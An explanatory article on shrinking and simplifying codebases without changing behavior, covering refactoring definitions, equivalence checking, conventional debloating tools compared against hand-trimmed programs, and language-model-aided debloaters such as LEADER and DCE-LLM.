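# Using language models to shrink and simplify codebases without breaking behavior

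## What counts as shrinking code without breaking it

Code reduction means making a program's source code smaller or simpler while preserving the behavior people use it for. Programs grow because developers add features faster than they retire them and often leave old code in place after writing its replacement. The result is usually called bloat, meaning code that a program contains but does not need for the behavior its users want. Bloat makes a program harder to understand. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also consumes resources and enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an intruder might get in.

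For a long time, programmers shrank code by hand or relied on compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, and on a few research tools. Developers now also use language models, often as coding agents that repeatedly read files, edit code, and run commands and tests. An agent can produce a shorter version of almost any function, but checking whether that version still does its job requires knowing what the change had to preserve.

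### Four kinds of code to remove

Dead code is code that can never run, or whose result never affects what the program does. Examples are a function that nothing calls and a calculation whose result the program overwrites before reading it. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) classifies dead code as Type I bloat, meaning code that is unnecessary for every user. Compilers are very good at removing it from the programs they produce, so it has little effect on how those programs run. But it stays in the source code, where people have to read it.

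Unwanted features are harder to judge because the code works and somebody may rely on it. Brown and colleagues call them Type II bloat, and whether a line counts as such depends on the user. For example, the Unix command `mkdir`, which creates directories, has an option `-m` that sets permissions on the new directory and an option `-p` that creates nested directories in one go. Bilal and colleagues trimmed `mkdir` by hand for a user who needs only `-m`. They deleted the branch that handles `-p`, then the function `make_path`, which had become dead code. The same edit breaks the program for anyone who needs `-p`.

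Duplicated code is used and needed, but it exists in more than one place. *A Survey of Software Refactoring* (Mens and Tourwé, 2004) gives the example of a program with separate classes (bundles of data and functions) for ASCII, PostScript and PDF documents, each with its own code for printing and previewing. Much of that code is likely to be the same. Merging the copies shortens the program and removes the risk that someone fixes one copy and forgets the others. But copies diverge over time, and two functions that look alike may differ in one condition that somebody added on purpose.

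That leaves code that runs, has a purpose and exists only once, but takes more lines or branches than the job requires. Deletion alone does not help here. A person or model has to write a replacement and give a reason to believe that it does the same thing.

### Two promises

Refactoring must preserve all of a program's behavior. The term comes from William Opdyke's doctoral dissertation, and *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) quotes his criterion that every input should give the same output before and after the change. Opdyke proposed ensuring this by checking preconditions before each edit, for instance that a new class's name is not already in use. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) adds that refactoring also needs a structural goal, because leaving a program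 alone preserves its behavior without improving it.

Working programmers often use "refactoring" more loosely, without meaning that behavior stays the same. *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) surveyed 328 Microsoft engineers who had used "refactor" or a variant of it to describe their own code changes. When asked to define refactoring, 46% did not mention preserving behavior. One engineer answered that strictly speaking behavior does not change, but that realistically people refactor while they add features or fix bugs. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a pull request described as refactoring leaves behavior unchanged.

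Debloating removes the code for unwanted features while keeping a stated set of features working. If $K$ is the set of inputs that exercise the kept features, then $P(x) = P'(x)$ has to hold only for $x$ in $K$, so the result depends on how the user specifies $K$. In Brown and colleagues' example of a file-compression program, an aggressive user keeps only the code that compresses a file and writes it to disk. A moderate user also keeps decompression and the integrity check, while a conservative user removes only a few peripheral features. Some tools accept a single command line as the specification. Others need test cases, which Brown and colleagues estimate can take several hours to write for a nontrivial program, because the cases also have to reach its security checks and error handling.

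*Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020) defines precisely what behavior debloating must preserve. Running a program $P$ on a chosen workload executes some subset of its instructions $S_P$. Debloating turns $P$ into a syntactically correct program $P'$ that has no more instructions than $P$, $|S_{P'}| \leq |S_P|$, and behaves as $P$ does on that workload. The definition imposes no condition on how $P'$ behaves for other inputs, so it may crash or return a wrong answer on them and still satisfy the definition.

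A debloater can make two kinds of mistake, which Bilal and colleagues call false removal (deleting code that should have stayed) and false retention (keeping code that should have gone). Counting either requires a fixed $K$.

### What counts as behavior

Mens and Tourwé remark that definitions of refactoring rarely define behavior precisely, and that producing the same outputs for the same inputs is often not enough. In real-time software, behavior also includes how long an operation takes, and in embedded software it may include memory and power use. A simplified function that takes twice as long to run could be a good refactoring in a payroll report but a defect in a motor controller.

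Observable behavior is what a user or a calling program can see: outputs, errors, saved state and, by some definitions, timing. The *General principles* chapter of the draft C++ standard has one of the more exact definitions. It covers accesses to memory that the programmer has marked as volatile, the data in files when the program ends, and the order of prompts and input on interactive devices, but not execution time. Under what C++ programmers call the as-if rule, a compiler may rearrange or drop anything else as long as these stay the same. For example, it may skip a calculation if nothing uses the value and no observable effect depends on it.

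Under that licence, a program can lose code that somebody wrote for a good reason. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) studies C and C++ programs that overwrite a password with zeros after using it, so that an attacker who later reads the memory won't find the password. No output depends on the zeros, so the compiler treats the write as dead and removes it, which the C standard permits. Of eleven well-known security projects in the study, only three had a wiping function that worked and used it consistently. Whether the write is dead code depends on whether the contents of discarded memory count as behavior.

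What counts as breaking code also depends on what its users rely on. Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb among software engineers, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable thing it does, documented or not. Other programs may rely on the wording of an error message or an unintended ordering of results. Anyone who simplifies a popular library has to choose which of these incidental behaviors to preserve, and careful people may choose differently.

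### Why no general procedure can settle it

Even if everyone agrees on what is observable, no tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program $A$ and input $a$, let $Q$ be a program that ignores its own input, runs $A$ on $a$, and then returns 0, and let $Z$ be a program that returns 0 immediately. $Q$ and $Z$ are equivalent exactly when $A$ stops on $a$, so a tool that decided equivalence would also decide halting.

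The same construction shows that a perfect dead-code detector is impossible. A line placed after the point where $Q$ runs $A$ is dead exactly when $A$ never stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, generalizes the result. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A tool can still be right about many programs, but if it must always give an answer, it has to err on one side. If it keeps any code it cannot show to be dead, it will be prone to false retention, which means keeping code it could have removed. If it instead deletes any code that did not run during its trials, it will be prone to false removal, which means deleting code the program needs.

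### Three checks on one function

In practice, people check each particular change. In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a changed program still behaves correctly. Three kinds matter here: a test suite, the original program, and a proof checker. A small Python function shows how they differ. It averages a list of numbers and returns 0 if the list is empty.

```python
def average(xs):
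    if len(xs) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

A model, or a hurried colleague, simplifies it:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

On an empty list, the new version divides by zero and crashes, whereas the old one returned 0. Replacing the whole body with a call to `mean` from Python's *statistics* module would also lose the 0, because `mean` raises an error when the data are empty, according to the module's documentation. Some people may reasonably prefer an error, but a program that used to receive 0 now fails, so the behavior has changed.

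A test suite is a fixed set of inputs and expected results. Suppose this one has a single test, which checks that the average of [1, 2, 3] is 2. Both versions pass, but the test doesn't cover empty lists. Mens and Tourwé reasonably call a full pass on an extensive suite "good evidence" that behavior was preserved, and Liang and colleagues ask reviewers to describe passing tests as evidence of tested behavior only. Mens and Tourwé also point out that a test may fail even though the program behaves as before, if it depends on the structure that the refactoring changed.

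Coverage, the share of a program's code that runs when its tests run, can mislead here. The test runs two of the original function's three statements and the only statement of the simplified one, so coverage rises from two thirds to 100% even though the function gets worse. A coverage-based debloating tool would make the same cut. If [1, 2, 3] is its entire workload, the line `return 0` never runs, so the tool deletes the guard, and the result still satisfies the Java definition.

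Bilal and colleagues found real deletions of this kind. Cov, a coverage-based tool, removed the lines in `mkdir` that report a failure to create a directory. No test had run those lines, because doing so would require provoking a failure inside the operating system, such as a disk fault. Blade, a delta debugging tool, deletes pieces of a program by trial and keeps the deletions that pass the tests. In `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files, it removed a guard that skips the entries for the current directory and its parent. Blade then ran the tests on the half-reduced program, which deleted the system directory `/bin` and crashed the whole process. More ordinary tests would not have helped much with guards like that one, because the danger depends on the environment in which the program runs.

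Conventional refactoring tools also lose guards. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in IntelliJ IDEA, a Java editor. A function checked a condition before it read the first element of an array. The editor's Extract Method command, which moves a piece of code into its own function, passed that element to the new function as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before a call, so the program now read the element even when the condition was false, and it crashed on an empty array. Experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the bug report at first.

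Differential execution means running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. The original program supplies the expected answers, so a computer can generate and test thousands of inputs, a practice known as differential fuzzing. Whether this tests the averaging function on an empty list depends on the input generator. If the generator draws list lengths evenly from 0 to 10, each trial has a one-in-eleven chance of producing the empty list, and fifty trials have about a 99% chance of including it. If it draws lengths from 1 to 10, no number of trials will include it. Liang and colleagues note that a mismatch disproves equivalence, but a finite run without one does not prove it. Differential execution also can't detect bugs that the new program copies from the original.

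Formal equivalence is a machine-checked proof that two programs give the same results on every allowed input. Here the two versions must agree on every list of numbers, and the proof splits into two cases. If the list has at least one element, the guard's condition is false, so the original runs its last line, which is the simplified version's only line, and the results agree. If the list is empty, the original returns 0 and the simplified version attempts 0/0, so the proof fails because 0 does not equal an error. A proof can also get stuck only because nobody has found the right argument yet, but here the empty list is a counterexample, so the two versions are not equivalent.

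A proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and the model has to match the language. Wayne explains in *divide by zero* that many theorem provers define 1/0 as 0, which is mathematically consistent but may not be good for a programming language. The proof assistant Lean follows this convention, and James Hanson objected in the Zulip Chat Archive's *I love grind* (2026) that it does not resemble standard mathematical practice. Under that definition, sum divided by length is 0 on the empty list, so both versions agree everywhere and the proof succeeds for a function that crashes in Python. To catch the fault, whoever sets up the proof has to model division as Python performs it, including the error. This is laborious for large languages. Mens and Tourwé note that a formal account of C++ is extremely difficult to write, so provers usually restrict which parts of the language a program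 may use.

The simplification is still valid if the allowed input includes only lists with at least one element. The proof then succeeds in a single step, but every place in the codebase that calls `average` has to guarantee a nonempty list.

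## Conventional debloating tools compared with hand-trimmed programs

Nearly all debloating tools that predate language models need evidence of which code the user wants. Some run the program on test inputs and delete the code the tests don't need. Others start from a fixed setting, such as a command-line option, and delete the code that setting makes unreachable. In comparisons with programs trimmed by hand, the test-based tools tended to remove too much code and the setting-based tools too little.

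### Deleting what the tests do not need

Programmers first used delta debugging to shrink programs that trigger a bug, so that whoever fixes the bug has less to read. The method needs a list of elements, such as a program's statements, and a check that returns yes or no. For bug hunting, the check is whether the bug still appears, and for debloating, it is whether the reduced program still compiles and passes its tests.

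The basic algorithm, ddmin, splits the list in half and checks whether either half alone is enough. If not, it splits the list into quarters, tries each quarter alone, and then tries the whole list minus each quarter. It continues from any smaller version that passes. If none passes, it tries smaller pieces, and it stops when pieces of a single element have failed too.

Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, trace ddmin on a C program of eight statements. Statement 1 opens the `main` function, and statements 2 to 8 each print a line. Statement 8 should print "Line 7" but prints "Line 10", and a test passes if that wrong line still appears. Neither half of the program passes, because statements 1 to 4 lack the faulty line and statements 5 to 8 do not compile without the opening of `main`. All four quarters fail too. Test 8 passes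 without statements 3 and 4, so the algorithm drops them. Test 13 removes statements 5 and 6, test 21 removes statement 2, and test 26 removes statement 7. The last two tests confirm that neither statement 1 nor statement 8 is enough alone. The run takes 28 tests, twelve of which repeat a combination that had already failed.

The procedure is the same when a test suite is used to verify the result. It deletes a security check as readily as a print statement if no test fails without it.

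The program ddmin returns is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element would make the check fail, but it need not be the smallest program that passes. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an eight-line Python program on which ddmin runs 30 tests and removes only one line. The program sets `c` to 3, later overwrites `c` with a value computed over several lines, and passes it to a function that crashes. ddmin deletes `c = 3` and then cannot remove any other line alone, because the remaining lines depend on one another. Assuming the function crashes on any number, keeping `c = 3` and deleting the whole calculation would leave only two lines, but ddmin never tries that combination.

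Chisel and Blade adapt delta debugging to whole programs. Chisel uses reinforcement learning, learning from the results of its own trials to predict which deletions will pass. Blade follows the program's nested structure, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of statements, according to Yuan, Leng and colleagues in *Studying and Improving the Soundness of Input-Based Feature-Oriented Debloating*. Recompiling and retesting after every deletion can take very long. When Brown and colleagues ran ten debloaters, Chisel averaged 282 minutes of processor time on small programs and 2,241 on medium-sized ones. The team spent 26 hours of engineering work getting the larger runs to finish within two days. Apart from one outlier program, every tool except Chisel and a commercial version of it averaged 25 minutes or less.

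Delta debugging can also delete code that the tests did run. *Studying and Understanding the Tradeoffs Between Generality and Reduction in Software Debloating* (Xin, Zhang and Orso, 2022) describes running Chisel on `mkdir` with two inputs, one that creates the directory `foo` and one that uses `-p` to create `foo/bar`. Chisel deleted the loop over the parent directories because the tests ran its body only once. The reduced program handles both inputs but fails on `-p foo/bar/baz`, which needs a second iteration.

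Cov, a baseline tool by Xin and colleagues, would have kept that loop. It runs the program on the inputs, records which statements execute, and deletes the others, along with leftovers such as an `if` with an empty body. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the program is deterministic, the reduced version will correctly handle any new input that exercises only code the original inputs exercised. Delta debugging guarantees nothing beyond the inputs it was given. A variant of Cov called CovA adds back whole functions that seem related to the wanted features, based on how often they run and how other functions depend on them.

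Razor works on compiled programs, whose source code may no longer be available. It runs the program on test inputs, logs the instructions that execute, and uses four heuristics to guess which other instructions the same features need. Then it writes a new file in which only the logged and guessed instructions can run. In tests by Brown and colleagues, these files were on average 1.5% to 17% larger than the originals, depending on the program's complexity, because Razor adds the trimmed code and disables the old code without removing it.

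### Fixing the settings in advance

Static specialization needs no test inputs. The user names a setting that will never change, and the tool writes it into the program as a constant and removes the code that can no longer run. Alhanahnah, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Lightweight, Multi-Stage, Compiler-Assisted Application Specialization*, explain their tool LMCAS on a small version of `wc`, the Unix program that counts lines and characters. Its main loop amounts to this:

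```c
while (read_line(buffer)) {
    if (count_chars) total_chars += decode(buffer);
    if (count_lines) total_lines++;
}
```

LMCAS splits a program at its "neck", the point where the program has finished reading its options and starts its real work. For a user who only ever runs `wc -l`, it executes the code before the neck with that option and records the resulting values: `count_chars` is 0 and `count_lines` is 1. It then writes these into the program as constants. The condition on `count_chars` is now always false, so its line goes, and with it the only call to `decode`. The condition on `count_lines` is always true, so only the increment remains:

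```c
while (read_line(buffer))
    total_lines++;
```

Most programs read their options in a loop, which is an obstacle to debloating because an ordinary compiler cannot tell in advance how many times the loop will run. Trimmer, which Sharif, Abubakar and colleagues describe in *TRIMMER*, replaces the loop with one copy of its body for each known option, then evaluates the copies until only a list of assignments is left. Occam, an older tool, also carries constants from the command line into the program. Alhanahnah and colleagues found that several programs crashed or behaved unexpectedly after Occam had processed them. Uber's Piranha removes stale feature flags on a similar principle.

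### Eleven programs trimmed by hand

Researchers have mostly judged debloating tools by how much code they remove and by test suites much like the ones that guided the deletions. Bilal and colleagues instead made reference versions by hand to compare with the tools' output. They took eleven C programs, from `mkdir` with 5,673 lines to the web server nginx with 80,357, and chose one feature to keep in each. Two of the researchers then trimmed every program independently.

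The people who trimmed the programs by hand began with the `main` function, where they deleted the branches for unwanted options and noted which global settings were now fixed. Then they simplified every condition in the remaining functions that depended on a fixed setting. In `rm`, for example, keeping only the `-rf` option means that verbose output is always off, so the code that reports each deleted file is unnecessary. They kept error handling and any code that makes the wanted feature faster. The trimmed versions contain between 36% of the original lines, for `uniq`, and 92%, for `sed`. The feature they kept in `sed` runs a script from a file, and such a script may use almost anything `sed` can do.

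They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.93 and the lowest, for `chown`, was 0.84. Most disagreements were over items one person had overlooked, such as an unused data structure or a repeated declaration.

Let $U$ be the set of lines in the original program, $G$ the lines in the hand-trimmed version, and $D$ the lines in a tool's output. The two error rates, in percent, are

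$$\text{FRm} = 100 \cdot \frac{|G \setminus D|}{|G|} \qquad \text{FRt} = 100 \cdot \frac{|D \setminus G|}{|U \setminus G|}$$

False removal (FRm) is the share of needed lines that the tool deleted, and false retention (FRt) is the share of unneeded lines that it kept. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,(100 - \text{FRt})(100 - \text{FRm})}{200 - \text{FRt} - \text{FRm}}$$

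A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so a tool that deletes nothing or everything scores 0.

Blade's result on `mkdir` shows why size reduction alone is a misleading measure. The hand-trimmed version keeps 2,967 lines and removes 2,706. Blade had a false removal rate of 90% and a false retention rate of 4%, so it deleted about 2,670 needed lines and kept about 108 unneeded ones. Its output had roughly 400 lines, a 93% reduction, but its F1 score was $2 \cdot 96 \cdot 10 / 106$, or 18%.

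Averaged over the programs that each tool could process, the results were:

| Tool | Basis for deleting | Unit compared | False removal | False retention | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | delta debugging | lines | 71% | 9% | 39% |
| Chisel | delta debugging | lines | 73% | 10% | 41% |
| Cov | coverage | lines | 55% | 24% | 55% |
| CovA | coverage plus related functions | lines | 29% | 57% | 52% |
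| LMCAS | fixed settings | functions | 5% | 85% | 20% |
| Trimmer | fixed settings | functions | 6% | 66% | 48% |
| Occam | fixed settings | functions | 0% | 80% | 29% |

Adding functions back, as CovA does, roughly halved Cov's false removals but more than doubled its false retentions. The static tools rarely removed a needed function but kept most of the unneeded ones. Their small false removal rates come almost entirely from `date`, where LMCAS removed 48% of the needed functions and Trimmer removed 37%.

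The scores for lines and for functions are not directly comparable. Specialization rewrites a program so heavily that Bilal and colleagues could not match individual instructions to the trimmed version, so they counted functions instead. A function counts as kept even if the tool emptied half of it or damaged it. Counting half-emptied functions may make the static tools look more wasteful than they are, while counting damaged ones may make them look safer. Razor has no scores because its output no longer has the function names needed for a comparison.

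### Which defects more tests would catch

Bilal and colleagues also read through the wrong deletions and sorted the damage into seven kinds. Earlier studies had reported only three of them.

Code that does not compile is the easiest failure to detect. Cov deletes lines by pattern matching without recompiling afterwards, and its version of nginx produced 1,489 compiler errors. Some occurred because Cov had deleted the code beneath `case` labels.

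Broken control flow is harder to spot, but ordinary tests can often find it. In `rm`, Blade deleted an `else`, so code from two alternative branches ran one after the other. In `bzip2`, it deleted the condition that ends a loop. Razor nested two independent checks in `sort` under a single `else`. Any input that reaches such code is likely to make the program hang or produce a wrong result, so a larger test suite would help.

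Better tests can keep debloating tools from removing some error handling. The original `uniq` prints a usage message and exits when given too many file names. Blade, Chisel and Razor all removed that code. Without it, the program could continue into code it was never meant to reach and loop forever, although Razor's version aborts when it reaches deleted code. One test with too many file names would have preserved the check, but the tester has to think of that case.

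Bilal and colleagues argue that no normal test suite would have saved the error message that Cov removed from `mkdir`, but a test that creates the same directory twice would probably reach the deleted lines. Those lines report error number 17, which on Linux means that the file already exists. The argument holds better for a disk fault or a full file system, which a test can only reach by simulating the failure.

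Leftover paths are broken pieces of an unwanted feature that remain in the trimmed program. When CovA trimmed `gzip` to support only decompression, it kept part of the compression code. Running this version with a compression option deletes the original file without writing a compressed one. Decompression tests can't find this fault because it lies in a feature the user asked to remove, so finding it requires testing the removed features too.

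A program that reads uninitialized variables can pass tests by luck, because the memory they occupy may happen to hold a harmless value. In `mkdir`, Blade deleted the line that sets a pointer, so a later call wrote to an arbitrary place in memory and corrupted the name of the new directory. That name could expose the program's memory. Chisel deleted the code in `rm` that sets safety options, including whether to ask before deleting. Tests find such defects more reliably when the program is compiled with a sanitizer, which makes it report invalid memory use as it runs.

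Removed thread locks are even harder to catch by testing. When `sort` uses several threads, they add work to a shared queue, and a lock ensures that only one thread changes the queue at a time. Blade removed the lock and the signal that wakes a waiting thread. This causes errors only if two threads reach the queue at the wrong moment, so the program can pass a test a thousand times and still lose work or freeze under heavy load.

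Blade deleted the check in `rm` for the current and parent directories. Without it, `rm` can climb out of the directory it was told to delete, and a trial run erased `/bin`. This is the one case in which running the tests did the harm. Another test could not have prevented it, because the trial itself runs the damaged program. The protection has to come from outside the program, and here the experiment ran in a container, an isolated and disposable environment.

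Much of this damage occurs because the tools delete checks and put nothing in their place. BlockAug, a method from Yuan and colleagues, replaces each deleted branch with code that prints a message and exits. The researchers first ran seven test-driven techniques on 18 programs and tested the results with fuzzers, programs that generate unusual inputs automatically. The techniques had removed 37% to 71% of the lines and introduced 49 to 93 crash-causing defects. About 35 of these appeared on inputs that used features the tools were supposed to keep. BlockAug removed more than 98% of the defects when applied to the four coverage-based techniques, and made the programs about 6% larger. However, the programs then rejected some inputs they might have handled correctly, and the share of related but unseen inputs that they handled fell by about 6%. Users are usually still better off, since a clear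 error message does less harm than a wrong answer.

### What happened when researchers ran the results

Xin and colleagues tested how often trimmed programs fail on inputs that the tools had not been given, which a comparison with hand-trimmed code does not show. On one of their two sets of programs, the versions that Chisel and a similar tool produced gave the right result on less than 44% of all test inputs and less than 56% of inputs related to the features they were meant to keep. Razor's versions did better, at 51% and 69%, but often crashed or hung.

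Brown and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing ten tools on twenty C and C++ programs. The tools produced 136 debloated programs, of which 90 could complete a test of the features they were supposed to keep. The researchers then checked those 90 with their own tool, DIFFER, which compares each debloated program with its original and checks that kept features give the same results and removed features give different ones. DIFFER found errors or crashes in 25 programs. Of the other 65, 39 still contained a feature the tool should have removed. That left 26 sound programs, or 13% of the 200 attempts.

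Twenty of the 26 successes came from tools that only remove library functions the program never calls. The other six were attempts to remove unwanted features, five of them on small programs. Chisel also "succeeded" on five of the larger programs by leaving their source code unchanged. The only consistent gains were smaller files and the failure of existing exploits, which often rely on code being at a known address. The researchers had a stake in the results because they built two of the ten tools, including the one that failed on every program.

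Static tools look worse in the runs by Brown and colleagues than they do against the answer key. Bilal and colleagues conclude that static tools avoid the defects they found in test-driven ones, but in these runs Occam, Trimmer and LMCAS all produced programs that crashed or gave wrong results on features they should have kept. Counting functions can't detect these errors, because a function with a wrong constant in it is still there. Programs that Trimmer and Occam had processed also took 28% to 76% longer to run on average, which changes behavior wherever timing matters.

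Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *RAZOR* that their tool does not introduce new security issues, but two later studies contradict this. Bilal and colleagues found that Razor had removed the error handling around the system call `mkdir` uses to create directories, and Yuan and colleagues list Razor among the techniques producing programs that fuzzers could crash.

### Java code that programs look up by name

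A static tool finds the code a program needs by following references from one piece of code to the next. Java programs can also use code without such references. They can look up a method or field by name while running (reflection), or load a whole class the same way (dynamic class loading). If the name comes from a settings file or the user, the code contains no reference for the tool to follow.

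*A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (Klauke, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) tests Deptrim, JShrink and ProGuard on 59 small cases covering 13 language features. Each case has a hand-made list of the classes, methods and fields it needs. With dynamic class loading, each tool kept only four of the six needed classes, two of the four needed methods and neither of the two needed fields. With reflection, JShrink and ProGuard deleted all five needed methods and half of the needed fields.

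Deptrim kept everything that the reflection cases needed. Klauke and colleagues credit this to its use of dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. But Deptrim removed nothing from those cases, so it scored perfectly by leaving the code unchanged. The same is true of its perfect scores on annotations, deserialization and overloading.

The researchers ran every output from which a tool had deleted needed code. Most crashed, including all five from JShrink. Four of ProGuard's seven kept running with changed behavior, which is harder to notice than a crash. This can happen in Java when a tool deletes a method that overrides one inherited from a parent class. Calls then go to the parent's method, which gives a different result.

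The test cases are artificial and designed to isolate one feature each, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in real projects. They still show which features a developer should look for before trusting one of these tools.

### How far to trust the hand-made answers

Bilal and colleagues trimmed only eleven programs by hand to compare with the tools' output. Nine are small Unix utilities from the set that Chisel's developers used, and only nginx is a server. All eleven are written in C, and most of the tools needed each program merged into a single file. The tools may have more trouble with larger projects that have many files and several languages.

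Each program also retains only one feature, which is the most drastic form of debloating. Developers who clean up a codebase usually want to remove one or two features and keep everything else. A test-driven tool might do worse on that task, because the tests would have to cover nearly the whole program. A static tool would have few fixed settings to use in deciding what code to remove.

The kappa of 0.93 measures how consistently the two researchers labeled lines. They shared a method, refined in weekly meetings during a pilot study, so they could agree on a line and both be wrong. They also agreed beforehand to keep error handling and code that only makes the program faster. The definition of debloating requires a program to behave as before only on the chosen inputs, so it doesn't require error handling if the user chooses no failing inputs. Most users would want both kinds of code, but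 every line of a fast path that a tool deletes counts as a false removal, even if the program still returns the right answer. So Blade's rate of 71% does not mean that 71% of what its programs should do is broken.

The claim that more tests would not solve the problem is also partly untested. Bilal and colleagues gave the test-driven tools a combined set of existing tests and did not vary its size or quality, so the study does not measure how much a better test suite would have reduced false removals. Their argument for the limits of testing, based on reading the deleted code, is persuasive for thread locks and for the guard in `rm`.

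## Experiments in which language models delete code

*Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a debloater benefits from better tests, a question Bilal and colleagues had left open. A language model wrote the extra tests. In the paper's tool, LEADER, the model also rewrites each function after two conventional analyses have produced comments on it. The experiment shows what test writing and function rewriting each contribute.

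### Tests written from the manual

LEADER starts from a few commands that the user wants to keep working. The model reads the program's manual page or help text and lists every feature with its options and some examples. It then identifies which features the user's commands belong to and writes more commands for those features. These extra commands should fill gaps in the user's set. In the Unix program `date`, for example, conventional tools deleted the block that reads time-zone offsets because none of the supplied commands contained an offset such as -0500.

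LEADER's debloating adviser then runs the original program on all the commands and marks every statement that never executes, much as Cov does. It also marks leftovers such as unused variables. The security adviser, CodeChecker, looks for faults without running the program. It compares the original with a version that lacks all the marked statements, and LEADER adds each new warning to the source as a comment beside the relevant line.

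The model receives one function at a time, with these marks and comments, and returns a shorter version. LEADER puts that version into the original program, compiles it and runs the user's commands. If something fails, the model receives the compiler error or the wrong output and tries again, up to three times.

LEADER uses the model's new commands only to see which statements run, so the model does not have to predict what the program should print. A badly chosen command just makes LEADER keep too much code. The final step is riskier because the published algorithm tests each shortened function separately in the original program, then combines the accepted ones without testing the result. If two functions contain the same check, deleting either copy may be harmless while deleting both breaks the program.

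Lin and colleagues illustrate the two advisers with a function from `date` that decides whether a character is white space. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```c
_Bool c_isspace(int c) {
    int tmp;
    if (c == 32) {          /* space */
        tmp = 1;
    } else if (c == 9) {    /* tab */
        tmp = 1;
    } else { ... }
    return tmp;
}
```

No supplied test contained a tab, so the second `tmp = 1` never ran, and every test-based tool in the comparison deleted it, leaving the branch for tabs empty. When `c` is a tab, `tmp` now has no defined value, and the function returns whatever was in memory.

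LEADER's version is a single statement that returns true for the space, the tab and four other white-space characters. When the researchers ran LEADER without the model-written tests, the model avoided the undefined value by dropping `tmp`, but its function recognized only the space and the line feed. This is safer than an undefined value, but it is still a false removal, because `date` now always treats a tab as an ordinary character.

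### How much the added tests help

The experiment covered 25 C programs, ranging from 382 lines to the 136,531 lines of the text editor vim. For each program, the researchers gave the tools a tenth of the available tests and kept the rest to check the results. They chose the split so that the hidden tests used the same features as the visible ones. On ten Unix utilities, the programs LEADER produced passed 96% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 73% for CovA, 69% for Razor and 55% for Chisel. On the other fifteen programs, LEADER averaged 95% and Razor, the closest competitor, 88%.

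Perfect scores were impossible because some programs print the current time. A version of Cov given all the tests, including the hidden ones, passed 98%.

Removing LEADER's parts one at a time on the ten utilities gave these averages:

| Version | Hidden tests passed | Statements removed | New security warnings per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LEADER | 96% | 54% | 35.9 |
| Without model-written tests | 63% | 76% | 38.1 |
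| Without the security adviser | 95% | 55% | 147.6 |
| Marked statements deleted mechanically, without the model's decision | 97% | 40% | 172.5 |

The added tests cut the share of failing hidden tests from 37% to 4%, but more code was kept. Nearly all the gain in preserved behavior comes from the added tests, since simply deleting unexecuted statements preserves behavior as well as the model does when both use the same tests. The model's rewriting removes more code and leaves fewer warnings.

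The security figures are less reliable than the test results. LEADER uses feedback from CodeChecker, which is also the tool that counts the warnings afterwards, and this gives it an advantage over competitors that don't use that feedback. Static analyzers also raise many false warnings, so a warning doesn't prove that the code has a flaw.

Automatically generated (fuzzed) inputs are a poor substitute for the model's commands. CovF, a variant of Cov that adds fuzzed inputs, produced utilities that ended normally in 98% of fuzzed runs but passed only 61% of the hidden tests. Random inputs mostly exercise the code that rejects bad input, while the model's commands are closer to what a user would type.

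LEADER ran mainly on DeepSeek-V2.5. It did about as well with GPT-4o, passing 95% of hidden tests on the utilities, and passed 89% with the much smaller CodeLlama-13B. All three models are now old. Their scores would probably be lower on an in-house program with a thin help text, because Unix utilities have thorough manuals and appear all over the internet, so a model may know from training how people use `sort` or `grep`.

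### Dead code labeled by other tools

Removing dead code doesn't require a list of features to keep, since nobody should need that code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCE-LLM*, trained two models to find dead code, explain it and write a corrected version. A small model, CodeBERT, first classifies a piece of code as normal, unused (its result never matters) or unreachable (it can never run). Only code classified as unused or unreachable goes to the second model.

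To locate the suspect lines, DCE-LLM deletes one line $l_i$ at a time and lets CodeBERT classify the code again. If $f(C)$ is the probability CodeBERT gives to a dead-code class for code $C$, the line's score is

$$a_i = \max\bigl(f(C) - f(C_{-i}),\ 0\bigr)$$

where $C_{-i}$ is the code without line $i$. A large drop suggests that the deleted line was what made the code look dead. Deleting an `if` or `while` line would wreck the program's structure, so DCE-LLM hides its condition from CodeBERT instead. The highest-scoring lines go to a language model, Qwen2-7B, which Chen and colleagues had trained further on 1,500 examples. It gives a verdict and an explanation and writes the repaired code.

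The training data come from Python and Java solutions that programmers submitted to online judges, websites that set programming problems and grade the answers. Chen and colleagues took the reports of two existing checkers, Vulture for Python and IntelliJ IDEA for Java, as correct for unused code. They created unreachable code by inserting blocks under conditions that are always false, such as a test of whether a number is smaller than its value rounded down. They wrote 62 such patterns, trained on 32 and tested on the other 30. IntelliJ recognized 18 of the 62.

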